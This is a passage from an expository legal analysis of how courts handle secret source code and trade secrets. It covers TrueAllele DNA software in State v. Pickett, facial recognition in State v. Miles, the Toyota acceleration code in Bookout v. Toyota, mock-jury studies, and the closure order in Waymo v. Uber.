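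Lemieux left other questions for a jury, including whether an analyst's bias had affected a particular sample. Karl Reich, another defence expert, worried about how jurors would interpret the figures. He said a likelihood ratio of 43,000 sounds enormous but is "not a big number when it comes to DNA", where ratios can reach the sextillions. He also wanted jurors to hear how complete the underlying DNA profile was. That would help them more than the source code, which few of them could read.

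### Testing or reading the code

Cybergenetics argues that testing shows whether a program works, so a defendant does not need to read the code. Perlin cited more than 30 validation studies, in which analysts ran TrueAllele on DNA mixtures prepared in a laboratory or taken from real cases. The company also lets defence experts try the program online without buying it. Guidelines from an American working group on DNA analysis call for testing and do not require code review. A test can measure how well the whole system performs and reveal mistakes that a reader might overlook in 170,000 lines of code.

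Many courts have agreed. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court held that scientists can validate a computerised process without public access to its code. By the time of Pickett's appeal, 18 courts had refused to allow an independent evaluation of TrueAllele's code. A Nebraska defendant made much the same objections as Pickett and called Adams as his consultant, but the trial judge still admitted the results, according to Midpage's *State v. Simmer*. The state's Supreme Court affirmed. According to Cybergenetics, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey upheld the use of TrueAllele in March 2026.

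The New Jersey panel called these decisions a "house of cards". *Foley* had relied on two studies without mentioning that Perlin co-authored both, and later courts had relied on *Foley*. None of the courts had considered whether the code carried out its method correctly. By then, Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele and advised on the seventh. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advised the White House, had warned in 2016 that developers' own tests, though appropriate, were not enough. It wanted groups with no connection to the developers to check both the science and the software.

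However, an outside laboratory could address the complaint about Perlin's authorship by running TrueAllele on its own samples, without access to the code. Reading the code becomes more important where testing has gaps. FST's hidden rule, for example, applied only when a sample contained certain combinations of variants. A validation study with few such samples might never trigger it, and even if it did, the testers might see nothing odd in the final number. Heimdahl and Matthews made the more general point that a program that behaves correctly on one set of samples may fail abruptly on another.

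Validation studies also don't cover later updates to the software. According to Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and justice, the version of TrueAllele in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. A code reviewer could compare the versions and focus on the changes, while a tester would have to repeat enough of the old studies to be confident that the changes had not introduced a fault.

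The panel also thought DNA software unusually hard to test because nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a mixture. Police can check a breath tester against a blood sample, but there is no equivalent for TrueAllele's figure, which depends on the assumptions in its model. This is true, but a laboratory can still test the program by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether it gives high ratios to those who contributed and low ones to those who did not. Probability theory also implies that, if the program's model is correct, no more than one in 1,000 unrelated people should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. A program that exceeds this limit is overstating the evidence. But a study with a few hundred comparisons cannot directly check a ratio in the billions.

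The best review would therefore combine the two approaches, as Adams asked to do in Pickett's case. He wanted to run the program while reading the code, so that he could look for unusual rules and design samples to trigger them. Cybergenetics' terms ruled this out because the defence would have to test the program in one place and read its code in another, with only handwritten notes to connect the two.

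New York's highest court has left the issue partly open. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), it upheld a conviction involving TrueAllele, and the majority rejected the defendant's claim to the code on the facts of his case. According to New York Appellate Digest, a separate opinion found that prosecutors had not shown that disinterested people with access to the code had properly validated the program. It considered the error harmless given the other evidence, but noted that the court could order access under a protective order in a future case.

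The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler went further than any of these judges. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), she argued that owners should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases, because ordinary discovery limits and a protective order already protect them enough. The New Jersey panel kept the privilege and required Pickett to overcome it, although a well-prepared defendant could meet the standard it set.

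### Facial-recognition code in State v. Miles

In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court applied the Pickett test to facial recognition. Fasciale, who had since joined that court, wrote the unanimous opinion.

Police investigating a fatal 2021 shooting in Jersey City showed video recorded near the scene to an informant, who recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave them an Instagram username. An officer ran the profile photograph through a facial-recognition system, which returned Tybear Miles as a possible match. Prosecutors later handed over the results of two searches. Miles ranked eighth out of ten candidates in one, and images of him filled the first five places in the other. Several people who knew Miles or the neighbourhood identified him from other footage, but no witness identified him as the gunman.

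Miles asked for the same 13 items that a New Jersey appeals court had granted in a 2023 robbery case, *State v. Arteaga*. They included the system's source code, its error rates, the photograph police had submitted and the full list of candidates. The trial judge ordered disclosure of all 13. Prosecutors objected that they had used the system only to find a suspect and would not rely on it at trial.

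In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) granted part of the request. Prosecutors had to identify the software and its version, provide key performance figures and information about the database and operator, and hand over the original photograph, any edited copies and the images the system matched to it. Miles could use this information to challenge the investigation or suggest that another candidate was the killer. Fasciale expected defendants in most such cases to need at least this much for a fair trial. Even the Attorney General had accepted that prosecutors should disclose basic information about how police used the system.

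The court reversed the order for source code and other proprietary information, but left Miles free to ask again. The trial judge had treated *Arteaga* as a checklist and had not considered whether Miles needed the code. Miles's lawyer admitted to the justices that he did not know how helpful it would be. Unlike Arteaga, Miles had not provided an expert declaration.

This approach lets a defendant start with information that is inexpensive to produce and that a lawyer can understand without specialist help. A high error rate or a heavily edited photograph might then give an expert a specific reason to ask for more. But the performance figures may come from tests under better conditions than those in the case, so a serious weakness may not appear in the first set of documents.

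The expert in *Arteaga* had also asked for more than code, including information about the model's training data and its performance on the relevant type of image. Facial-recognition systems learn from examples, so even the complete source code might not explain why a system ranked Miles eighth in one search and first in another.

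## How a jury heard the code evidence in Bookout v. Toyota

In October 2013 an Oklahoma County jury heard what reviewers had found in Toyota's secret source code. Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving an Oklahoma highway in September 2007 when her 2005 Toyota Camry sped down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died, and Bookout spent five months recovering.

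Bookout and Schwarz's family both blamed Toyota's electronic throttle control, in which a computer uses the position of the accelerator pedal to set how much air enters the engine. *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013) reports that, of several hundred such lawsuits, theirs was the first in which a jury heard extensive testimony from specialists in embedded systems, the computers inside products such as cars and pacemakers.

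### The room in Maryland

The terms for reviewing the code came from a federal court in California, where Judge James Selna was handling more than 100 related lawsuits. Claims Journal reported that in June 2010 he agreed to a separate, stricter protective order for source code, which Toyota called its "crown jewel". Toyota also wanted to keep its confidential papers from any expert who had worked for a rival carmaker in the past year. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that most people who understood the subject had worked for other companies, and Selna generally excluded only rivals' current employees. The Northern District of California's model order would have excluded former employees too.

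Toyota had also proposed that the plaintiffs' engineers see only a few lines at a time and delete them every evening. IEEE Spectrum's *Lawyers Suing Toyota Attack NASA Sudden Unintended Acceleration Study* expressed doubt that anyone could find much under such conditions. In April 2011 Toyota agreed to share the code and said it was confident the evidence would show no defect. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011) reported an estimate that the review could take a year and cost up to $1.5 million.

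In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers, described leading a team of seven engineers that began work in January 2012 in a secure room in Maryland. He told the jury that the code review had taken about 18 months of calendar time. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm that investigates vehicle safety, put it at more than 20 months. The firm described five cubicles in a room the size of a hotel room, with guards who made sure that nobody carried paper in or out or wore a belt or watch.

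The guards were strict about what left the room, but the reviewers were allowed to do more than read the code. They ran parts of the engine software in a simulator, and the plaintiffs' side tested the reviewers' findings in real Camrys. Cybergenetics' terms in State v. Pickett would have ruled out that combination, and Eifert later refused to give Ford's customers an editable copy of the code for similar experiments.

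Barr's expert report ran to more than 800 pages. Only a few lawyers had the full version, according to EE Times (2013), though a redacted one was on file in the federal court. *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reported that Toyota asked that court in August 2013 to strike Barr's report. The following month, Judge Patricia Parrish, who presided over the Oklahoma trial, denied Toyota's motion against Barr in that case.

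### Two witnesses and one reading of the code

Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for the plaintiffs on 11 October. He called Toyota's source code poor without having seen it. When the plaintiffs' lawyer asked why he had not reviewed it, he said he had tried several times to get access but had not succeeded.

Toyota's lawyers objected at once, out of the jury's hearing. According to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), they argued that the answer put Toyota in a false light because Selna had made the decision, and he had already given access to 12 of the plaintiffs' experts. Only three or four of those experts were working on this case, and Toyota's lawyers said the plaintiffs could have called one of the others. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that Toyota had opposed Koopman's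 access. Parrish then told the jurors that the code was highly confidential, that Toyota had objected to letting more people see it, and that Selna had not allowed it, but she did not mention the 12 experts who already had access.

Schulman had worried that jurors would discount an expert's findings without learning who had limited her access. Parrish's explanation addressed that concern but did not indicate how many people had already seen the code.

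Koopman relied on summaries by Barr's team and by NASA, which had examined the same electronics earlier. He said he had reviewed many designs before their code existed, so his opinions about Toyota's design didn't depend on reading the code. His opinions about the code's quality did depend on other people's reading of it, largely Barr's. Although the jury heard both experts criticise the code, Koopman's criticism was therefore not an independent check on Barr's.

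Barr had counted 81,514 violations of MISRA-C, a set of industry rules for writing safe programs in C. A Toyota employee had written in a paper that every 30 violations were associated with an average of three minor bugs and one major one. Koopman divided 81,514 by 30 and told the jury that this predicted 2,717 major bugs. He said it was not an exact count, "but it is not ten". Jurors could easily remember that figure, but an average from one set of programs may not hold for another. The calculation also gave no reason to think that any of the predicted bugs could open a throttle.

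His explanation of why testing could not prove the car safe was sounder. He credited Toyota with 35 million miles of vehicle tests, or about 1.2 million hours at 30 miles an hour. If Toyota sold 400,000 Camrys in a year and each ran for an hour a day, those cars would run for 146 million hours in their first year. A fault that occurs once in 20 million hours would probably never appear in the tests, but it would affect about seven of those cars a year.

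Koopman argued that a safe design needs two independent computers, each with its own reading of the pedal. If the readings disagree, for example 16 degrees on one and 30 on the other, the computers shut the system down. He described the separation between them as a moat that no fault can cross. In his opinion, Toyota's two chips were on the same side of the moat because they shared the component that converted the pedal's voltages into numbers.

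### From a changed bit to a stuck throttle

Barr's slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, included a short example of C code that picks the larger of two numbers, so that jurors would know what source code looks like. He then compared the engine software to a phone on which one app has crashed while the others still work. The Camry's main processor had 24 such apps, called tasks, and all of them were supposed to keep running.

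The task that mattered most had a name that Toyota considered secret. As the trial excerpt in *TOYOTA Silencing the TRUTH in TOYOTA'S own Memos* (2014) shows, Parrish sent out everyone without access to the code while Barr identified it, after which he called it "Task X" so that the public could stay. His explanation of how its failure could cause unintended acceleration went roughly as follows:

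1. The operating system, which shares out the processor's time, keeps a list with one bit for each task. If the bit is 1, the task runs. If it is 0, the operating system ignores the task.
2. Task X normally runs many times a second. It reads the accelerator pedal, works out how far the throttle should open, and stores the answer in memory as a number, such as 50 percent.
3. A different task reads that number and drives the motor that moves the throttle.
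4. A fault changes Task X's bit from 1 to 0. Task X stops, but the motor task carries on.
5. Nothing updates the stored number any more, so the throttle stays half open whatever the driver does with the accelerator. If a fault also changes the number, the throttle may open further.

A random hardware fault can change a bit in memory, and so can software that writes to the wrong place. Barr's main example of the software fault was stack overflow. The stack is a fixed-size area where a program keeps temporary data, and if it overflows, it can overwrite other data. The Camry's stack held 4,096 bytes, and Barr calculated that the software could fill 94 percent of it. His calculation left out functions that call themselves, which could use more.

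The jurors also had to understand why Toyota's safeguards might not work. Toyota kept second copies of many important values to catch changes like this, but Barr found no copy of the task list or the throttle command. The main processor's fail-safes were in Task X, so they stopped when it did. A "watchdog" timer was supposed to restart the computer if the software froze, but it could not detect the death of most tasks.

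That left a check on a second chip. If Task X died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, this chip would detect that the main processor had not responded, cut the throttle to idle after about 200 milliseconds, and stall the engine about three seconds later. But if the driver's foot was already on the brake when Task X died, even lightly, the check did nothing until the driver lifted that foot completely, which a driver in a runaway car has strong reason not to do.

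Barr backed this up with tests on real cars, in which engineers deliberately killed the task. In one, a Camry with its cruise control set to 68 miles an hour accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. Jurors could follow that result on a graph without reading any code. The test showed what happens after the bit changes, but not how often a bit changes on the road. Nobody could test every possible failure, because each of the 24 tasks can be running or dead, which makes 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million, before counting driving conditions.

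Jurors could follow each of the five steps but had no way to check that the task list lacked a second copy. For that, they depended on Barr and on whatever Toyota's expert said in reply.

Toyota kept only some of its secrets through the trial. The task names stayed out of the public record. The published transcript has the number of tasks blacked out, but the redacted slides, which are public, give it as 24. Toyota also alleged that someone had posted the unredacted slides online, and it suspected a subcontractor at a translation service that its own lawyers had hired.

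### Why NASA had reached a different result

In 2010, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for car safety, asked NASA engineers to examine Toyota's electronics. In their 2011 report, the engineers said they had not found a software defect that explained the complaints of sudden acceleration. They did not rule one out, and wrote that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove such complex software free of errors. Both Toyota's critics and its defenders could therefore cite the report.

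| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Working for | The regulator | Lawyers suing Toyota |
| Second chip's code | Toyota did not provide it | Reviewed |
| Operating system's internals | No time to review them | Reviewed |
| Protection against changed bits in the main chip's memory | Toyota told NASA that it existed | Found none in the 2005 Camry |
| Largest possible use of the stack | 41 percent, according to Toyota | 94 percent |
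| Coding rules | 7,134 violations of 35 rules | 81,514 violations of the full 2004 set |

Barr supplied most of this comparison, and because the plaintiffs were paying him, he had good reason to make NASA's review look incomplete. But Toyota's expert could have checked several of the items against the code or the hardware. For example, Barr told the jury that Toyota had misinformed NASA by email about the protection against changed bits. Such an error matters because an engineer who believes that the hardware corrects changed bits has little reason to investigate what happens when one changes.

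NASA had relied on Toyota's answers on points that Barr's team could check for itself. The lawsuit also gave his team much more time, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could question Toyota's engineers under oath. A government agency is not always better able than a private litigant to examine a company's secrets, even when the company is cooperating.

The two reviews also had different tasks. NASA was looking for a defect that would explain complaints across many cars. Barr looked for that too, but at trial he had to persuade the jury only that a software failure had more likely than not caused one crash. His team found that a single fault could open the throttle without any fail-safe reliably stopping it. That is a serious design defect, and NASA's failure to find it doesn't contradict his team's finding. The finding didn't settle whether the fault had ever happened to a driver.

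### Toyota's answer and the verdict

Toyota blamed the driver. According to Koopman (2014), it also called its own software expert, a Mr. Arora of the engineering consultancy Exponent. By Barr's account, Toyota's expert described several layers of protection and called the brake check a deliberate fail-safe. Barr replied that a proper fail-safe would not wait for the driver to take a foot off the brake in an emergency. Ishii, a Toyota engineer, had said in a deposition that all software has bugs and that what matters is whether a bug is important. This was a fair answer to Koopman's prediction of 2,717 bugs, but it was less convincing as an answer to the death of Task X.

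The published record favours the plaintiffs. Soon after the trial, Ladkin (2013) pointed out in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota motor transcript)* that only Barr's testimony was available, and none of the evidence from Toyota's experts. People reading about the case at the time therefore saw less of Toyota's defence than the jury had.

Barr could not say with certainty which software defect had caused the crash because, he explained, restarting the car cleared the problem and left no record. So he argued largely by elimination. Inspectors had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. There was also witness evidence that Bookout had been alert and using the brakes. Barr concluded that Task X had probably died, and that Bookout could not stop because the brakes had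 lost their vacuum assist.

This theory holds only if Bookout had her foot on the brake when the task died and never fully lifted it. Barr answered that many drivers who pump the brakes don't fully release the pedal. A consultant writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) called the theory "not credible" and presented the trial as an example of how technical arguments that sound convincing can lead a jury to a wrong conclusion. He had not seen Toyota's code, and he disclosed that after he reviewed the trial materials, several carmakers had hired his company.

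Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, observed that once Barr had established that the defects existed, Toyota had no good way to show they had not caused this crash. The plaintiffs formally carried the burden of proof, but when a defect leaves no trace, ruling it out as the cause is in practice almost as hard for a manufacturer as proving it is for a driver.

The jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $3 million in compensation, half for each victim. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could do so.

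Afterwards a dozen jurors asked to stay and discuss the trial with Parrish and the plaintiffs' lawyers. Graham Esdale, one of those lawyers, told Safety Research & Strategies that the jurors were ready to punish Toyota for its conduct and for a cover-up. He also said the verdict rested partly on two skid marks, 150 and 25 feet long, which he thought showed that Bookout had been braking. The marks came from the rear tyres after she pulled the parking brake. They are strong evidence that she was trying to stop, but they don't show which pedal she was pressing.

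The jurors' request to stay suggests that they had not given up on the case after weeks of technical evidence, but it doesn't show how well they understood Task X. A juror could have reached the verdict by following all five steps of Barr's explanation, by trusting Barr more than Toyota's expert, or by relying on the skid marks or a 2007 email that Barr read aloud, in which Toyota employees wrote that fail-safe technology was not in their engineering division's "DNA". Nobody tested the jurors on what they had learned, and the account of their views comes from Esdale, who had just won the case.

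### What mock jurors understood

Researchers can test comprehension directly by showing the same trial to many juries. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2005) did this in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* with 480 people from the jury pool in New Castle County, Delaware. The participants formed 60 juries of eight and watched a video of an armed-robbery trial in which two experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA evidence. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child and identifies people less precisely than the DNA in a standard test.

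The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six conditions. Some only watched the video and deliberated. Others could take notes, and some of the note-takers also got help, such as a chance to submit questions, a checklist for the DNA evidence, or a notebook. The notebook contained blank paper, copies of both experts' slides, the checklist, a glossary and a list of witnesses. Everyone took a comprehension test before and after deliberating.

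*Science in the jury box*, by Hans, Kaye and colleagues, described the jurors' comprehension as moderately good, although some made mistakes in defining mitochondrial DNA or working out what it meant for the case. Scores were higher after deliberation and among people with more education. Talking the evidence through seems to help, perhaps because jurors who understand a point can explain it to the rest.

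The notebook was the most promising aid. According to *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2006), jurors who had both notes and a notebook scored higher after deliberation than jurors who had only notes. Jurors said all four aids helped them, but their test scores were more mixed, so their own opinion is not a reliable measure. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it had only about ten juries in each of its six conditions (60 in total) and members of one jury influence each other's answers.

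Broader research supports some confidence in juries. *Testing Jury Reforms* (Hans, Dann and colleagues, 2005) reported that verdicts correlate strongly with the weight of the evidence. But a jury can weigh a whole case sensibly and still misunderstand one technical part of it, particularly if other evidence supports the same conclusion.

The DNA experiment is only a rough guide to a case like Bookout. The researchers could mark their test because the basic facts about mitochondrial DNA are undisputed. They could have written a similar test on Barr's evidence, asking, for instance, which fail-safes stop working when Task X dies. But they could not have marked the jurors' answer on what caused the crash, because engineers who studied the trial afterwards still disagreed about it.

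Secrecy would also make the jury aids harder to use. Dann and colleagues had the judge pass jurors' questions to a DNA expert outside the courtroom. In Bookout, anyone answering a detailed question about the code would have needed access to it, and the outside experts with access were working for one side or the other. A notebook with copies of Barr's slides would have given every juror secret material, although the court could have collected the notebooks each evening. Much of the explanation would still have made sense after redaction, because jurors could understand what Task X does without knowing its real name.

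## Secret evidence in the open courtroom of Waymo v. Uber

In Bookout v. Toyota, the judge could protect a secret name by sending people out of the courtroom while a witness said it. The case was about a crash, and the code was only part of the evidence. In a trade-secret case, the parties fight over the secret itself. The owner must show the jury what the secret is and persuade them that the other side took it, while the public normally has a right to watch.

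Pre-trial protective orders generally leave the trial judge to decide how to handle secret evidence in open court. In 1982 a federal court in New York explained that if judges never closed the courtroom, the owner of a trade secret would have to either let a rival keep using it or sue and permanently lose its value. When the driverless-car company Waymo took Uber to trial in San Francisco in February 2018, Judge William Alsup mostly let the public stay but hid the secret exhibits from them.

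### When a judge may close a courtroom

The Supreme Court has set three conditions for closing a criminal proceeding, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Order* (2008) lists:

1. closure serves a compelling interest
2. without closure, there is a substantial probability of harm to that interest
3. no alternative to closure would adequately protect it

The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether the same test governs civil trials. In *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia*, the 1980 case that established the public's right to attend criminal trials, Justice Stewart wrote that protecting trade secrets might justify excluding the public from parts of a civil trial. Lower courts have reached different answers. The federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey requires "good cause", and generally accepts that a threat to a trade secret is enough.

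Congress has also given judges a duty to protect trade secrets. Under section 1835 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a court "shall enter such orders" as are necessary and appropriate to keep a trade secret confidential, consistent with the rules of procedure and evidence and other applicable laws. Congress passed the section in 1996 as part of a law that made stealing trade secrets a federal crime. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1139*, Congress wanted to encourage companies to report thefts, which they might not do if a prosecution would expose their secrets. Since 2016, owners have been able to sue in federal court under the same chapter, so the duty applies in those cases too.

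Under section 1835, before a judge may order the disclosure of anything the owner claims as a trade secret, the owner must also have a chance to explain, in a sealed filing, why it should stay confidential. But the owner can't veto disclosure, and the section doesn't mention closing courtrooms. A judge can keep the courtroom open and still comply by protecting the secret in some other way.

Bandyopadhyay and McGlynn, in *Preserving Trade Secrets at District Court Hearings and Trials*, collected rulings that show how much the results vary.

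| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| CDA of America v. Midland Life, Ohio, 2006 | Closed the trial only while parties testified about what they claimed as a trade secret |
| U.S. v. Zhang, western federal appeals court, 2014 | Upheld closure for one witness, who testified about the contents of the allegedly stolen documents |
| 3A Composites v. United Industries, Arkansas, 2015 | Refused closure, because sealing the exhibits during the trial was enough |
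| BP America v. Hamer, Colorado, 2019 | Restricted public access to a hearing on a preliminary injunction |

Much of the disagreement is over alternatives to closing the courtroom. The first two conditions are often easy to meet, because a real trade secret is usually worth protecting and discussing it in front of competitors would usually harm its owner. The owner then has to explain why only excluding the public would protect the secret.

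### What Waymo wanted to keep from the public

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, sued Uber in February 2017. It alleged that a former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before founding Ottomotto, a driverless-truck company that Uber bought. The dispute centred on lidar, a sensor that maps a car's surroundings with lasers. Waymo originally claimed that Uber had taken more than a hundred trade secrets, but narrowed the claim to eight by the time of the trial.

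In September 2017, shortly before the trial was first due to start, Waymo asked Alsup to close the courtroom whenever the evidence touched on any of four subjects:

- the substance of its alleged trade secrets
- the terms of Google's mergers and acquisitions, and of Waymo's collaboration with Lyft, Uber's main competitor
- Waymo's unpublished finances, projections and business plans
- confidential information about its current and former employees

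Only the first of these concerned the technology Uber had allegedly stolen. The others were a large company's ordinary private business, and they would have come up throughout the trial because Waymo was seeking $1.9 billion in damages and accusing a former employee of betraying it.

Neither company had much reason to speak for the public, so Alsup invited the news organisations covering the case to oppose the motion, Courthouse News reported, and eleven of them did so together. According to their law firm, Ballard Spahr, they argued that the First Amendment gave the public a right to attend civil trials, and that Waymo could not overcome it just by using the words "trade secrets" and predicting harm. They added that even if Waymo could show that harm was likely, it had not explained why lawyers couldn't phrase their questions carefully or show documents only to the witness and the jury.

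Gizmodo, one of the objectors, also argued that a closed courtroom would hide the evidence about whether closure was justified, a problem that applies to secret evidence generally. Part of Uber's defence was that some of the claimed secrets were common engineering knowledge. If that was right, there was no reason to hide them, and the public ought to know that Waymo had exaggerated. Gizmodo also pointed out that the courts hearing Apple v. Samsung had heard that case for years without closing the courtroom.

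Waymo then conceded that closure should cover only the substance of a trade secret, not every reference to one. It also offered to black out employees' names in exhibits about pay and promised to help produce a redacted transcript quickly.

Lyft, which was not a party, joined the dispute to support Waymo but proposed a compromise in which the jury could read the text of a confidential agreement on a screen while lawyers and witnesses discussed it in general terms. The news organisations did not object. Lyft had its own secrets at stake, but it accepted that jurors could read its contracts as long as the gallery could not.

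### The order of 18 January 2018

In *Order re Motion to Close Courtroom*, Alsup (2018) denied Waymo's request but left room for exceptions. The order is less than three pages long and relies on four measures.

The first was technical. The courtroom had separate screens for the witness, the jury and the gallery, so the judge's courtroom deputy could show a confidential drawing to the witness and jurors while keeping the gallery's screens blank. The lawyers had to tell the deputy when to restrict the display. Alsup thought this would protect "most, if not all" of the information that truly deserved it.

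Alsup also told the two sides to agree on how lawyers and witnesses would talk about confidential material, since a witness could reveal the contents of a hidden drawing by reading them aloud. Wherever possible, they were to use terms general enough for the public to stay in the courtroom. For most purposes, they could refer to an alleged trade secret by its number and subject matter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already used numbers in its draft jury instructions, which listed nine alleged secrets, including numbers 2, 7, 90 and 111, and left their description to a trial exhibit.

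Each side already kept a running list of the witnesses it planned to call. It now had to mark on that list any item of evidence or argument that might still require closing the courtroom, and Alsup would decide each one separately. Having to defend each request gave the companies a reason to ask for less closure.

Finally, witnesses whose testimony required a closed courtroom had to appear first or last in the day, unless someone found a better solution. Reporters could then arrive late or leave early instead of waiting in a corridor for an unknown time. The rule also made the number of closures more visible to the judge, who had to schedule each one.

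Alsup's order did not go through the three conditions for closure, but the screens address the third. When a courtroom can show a document to jurors but not to the gallery, it is much harder for the owner to argue that only closure will protect it. The measures also cost little because the equipment was already there. Alsup had not ruled out closure altogether, and had cleared the room for a pre-trial hearing about two of the secrets, according to Courthouse News.

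Other judges have since insisted on similar precision for sealed papers. *When Trade Secrets Meet Public Record* (Murray, 2026) describes a patent case between Novo Nordisk and Apotex. Both companies asked to file a single sealing request after the briefing on what the patent meant. It would have covered their briefs, any hearing transcript and a decision the judge had not yet written. A magistrate judge in New Jersey refused in January 2026. In a 2025 case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, a New York court held that the parties' agreement to keep documents confidential was not a good enough reason to seal them.

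### A public question about a hidden exhibit

As an invented example of the method, suppose that Trade Secret 500 is the spacing of the lasers on a circuit board. Waymo's lawyer has prepared a table with rows labelled A to F. Each row gives the distance between two neighbouring lasers, first on Waymo's board and then on Uber's.

Before calling an engineer to testify, the lawyer tells the deputy that only the witness and the jury may see the table. In open court, the lawyer then asks the engineer to look at row C and say whether the two figures are the same, and the engineer says they are. Asked how many of the six rows match, the engineer answers five. The lawyer asks whether two teams working separately would be likely to choose the same five distances, and the engineer says no, because designers have many workable options.

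A reporter or an Uber manager in the gallery now knows that the secret concerns the spacing of lasers, that five of six measurements match, and that Waymo's witness doesn't believe this is a coincidence. Neither has learned any of the distances. The jurors know all of this and can also check the five matches themselves.

Cross-examination is harder. Uber's lawyer wants to show that the distances follow from a standard optics formula, so any competent team would have arrived at them. The lawyer can put the textbook page on every screen because it's public, but showing that the formula produces Waymo's figures requires working through it with Waymo's numbers. The lawyer could display the calculation to the jury and ask the engineer to confirm each line without reading it aloud. That might work for a short calculation. But if the engineer disputes a step, they will soon be arguing about "the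 figure on the third line", and jurors may lose track. Closing the courtroom for a few minutes would then be fairer to Uber than continuing without saying the numbers aloud.

This method therefore suits comparisons better than explanations. A witness can say that two things match without describing either, but can seldom say why something works without describing it. This may favour the side alleging copying, whose main point is that two designs look alike, over the side that has to give an innocent reason for the similarity.

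The method also depends on everyone remembering the rules. A witness under pressure may blurt out a confidential number, and the deputy, who can switch off a screen, can't stop the public from hearing it.

### Four days of trial

The trial opened on 5 February 2018. Sarah Jeong, a journalist with legal training who covered it for The Verge, described the fourth day in *I'm not so sure Waymo's going to win against Uber*. Waymo had used only 45 minutes of its time behind closed doors before then, including part of its opening statement, and it used another 15 minutes that day. Alsup's order had worked in that the public could attend nearly all of the trial.

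Much of what the jury had to decide could be argued in public. To win, Waymo had to prove that its designs were valuable because they were secret and that it had taken reasonable care to protect them. Pierre-Yves Droz, who led its lidar work, testified that its sensor cost about $4,000, compared with $75,000 for a commercially available medium-range sensor from Velodyne. Uber produced an email in which another engineer, Sasha Zbrozek, called the circuit designs "low-value". Zbrozek told the jury he meant that the company treated hardware as less important than software. Courthouse News reported that Droz also admitted he had once taken an old lidar to the Burning Man festival for an art installation. Jurors and reporters could weigh this testimony equally well because none of it depended on how the sensor worked.

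The public learned much less about the secrets themselves. After four days in the courtroom, Jeong still could not tell whether the eight secrets were circuit boards, the position of parts on the boards, or something else. She had expected the core of the case to be hidden, but she wondered how Waymo could have explained eight pieces of technology to a jury in 45 minutes. Alsup had told the lawyers to identify each secret by both number and subject matter. If they had consistently stated the subject matter in public, a careful observer should have known at least roughly what each secret concerned.

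Waymo also kept material secret that did not need to be. When the public returned after the closed part of its opening statement, Alsup told reporters that "only about two-thirds of it deserved to be sealed". The rest included general material about lidar and what he called "stuff that looked like promotional videos". He complained that Waymo was giving the jury the impression that it had invented lidar and self-driving cars. The public could not have noticed this from outside the courtroom. The itemised requests were supposed to prevent unnecessary secrecy, but a judge approves a request before hearing the evidence and learns only afterwards how the lawyers used the closed session.

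Alsup's sharpest criticism concerned a single drawing. In December 2016 a circuit-board manufacturer accidentally sent a Waymo engineer an email meant for Ottomotto. The attached drawing showed a board that looked to the engineer very much like one of Waymo's. The discovery alarmed Waymo's managers, and at trial its lawyers showed the drawing to the jury but not the gallery. But the drawing related to Trade Secret 96, which was no longer part of the case. With the jury out of the room, Alsup accused the lawyers of trying to "screw that into the case."

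The order did not address one danger of jury-only exhibits. When a screen goes dark for everyone else, jurors may reasonably assume they are looking at something important. A lawyer can exploit that assumption, and outsiders who might have recognised the exhibit as irrelevant or commonplace never see it. In Waymo v. Uber, the opposing lawyers and an unusually attentive judge were the only safeguards.

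The companies settled on 9 February, the fifth day of the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its own cars. The trial is good evidence that a court can show secrets to jurors with the public present. It doesn't show whether jurors can reach a sound verdict from evidence shown this way, because the jury never deliberated.

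### What binds the jurors

Jurors saw material that Uber's own managers could not, after far less vetting than the experts who had studied it before the trial. A juror's only vetting is questioning in court during jury selection, when the lawyers can try to remove anyone with ties to either company or its competitors.

Alsup's order did not require jurors to sign an undertaking, although the same court's model orders require mock jurors to sign one. It also did not mention the jurors' notes or the exhibits they would have used while deliberating.

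Real jurors are subject to the judge's instructions instead. Federal judges routinely tell them not to discuss the case with anyone outside the jury, or do their own research, until they reach a verdict. A juror who disobeys can face contempt proceedings. During deliberations, jurors normally have the exhibits admitted into evidence, including sealed ones. Judges who allow note-taking generally have jurors leave their notes at the courthouse overnight, and court staff usually collect and destroy the notes when the trial ends.

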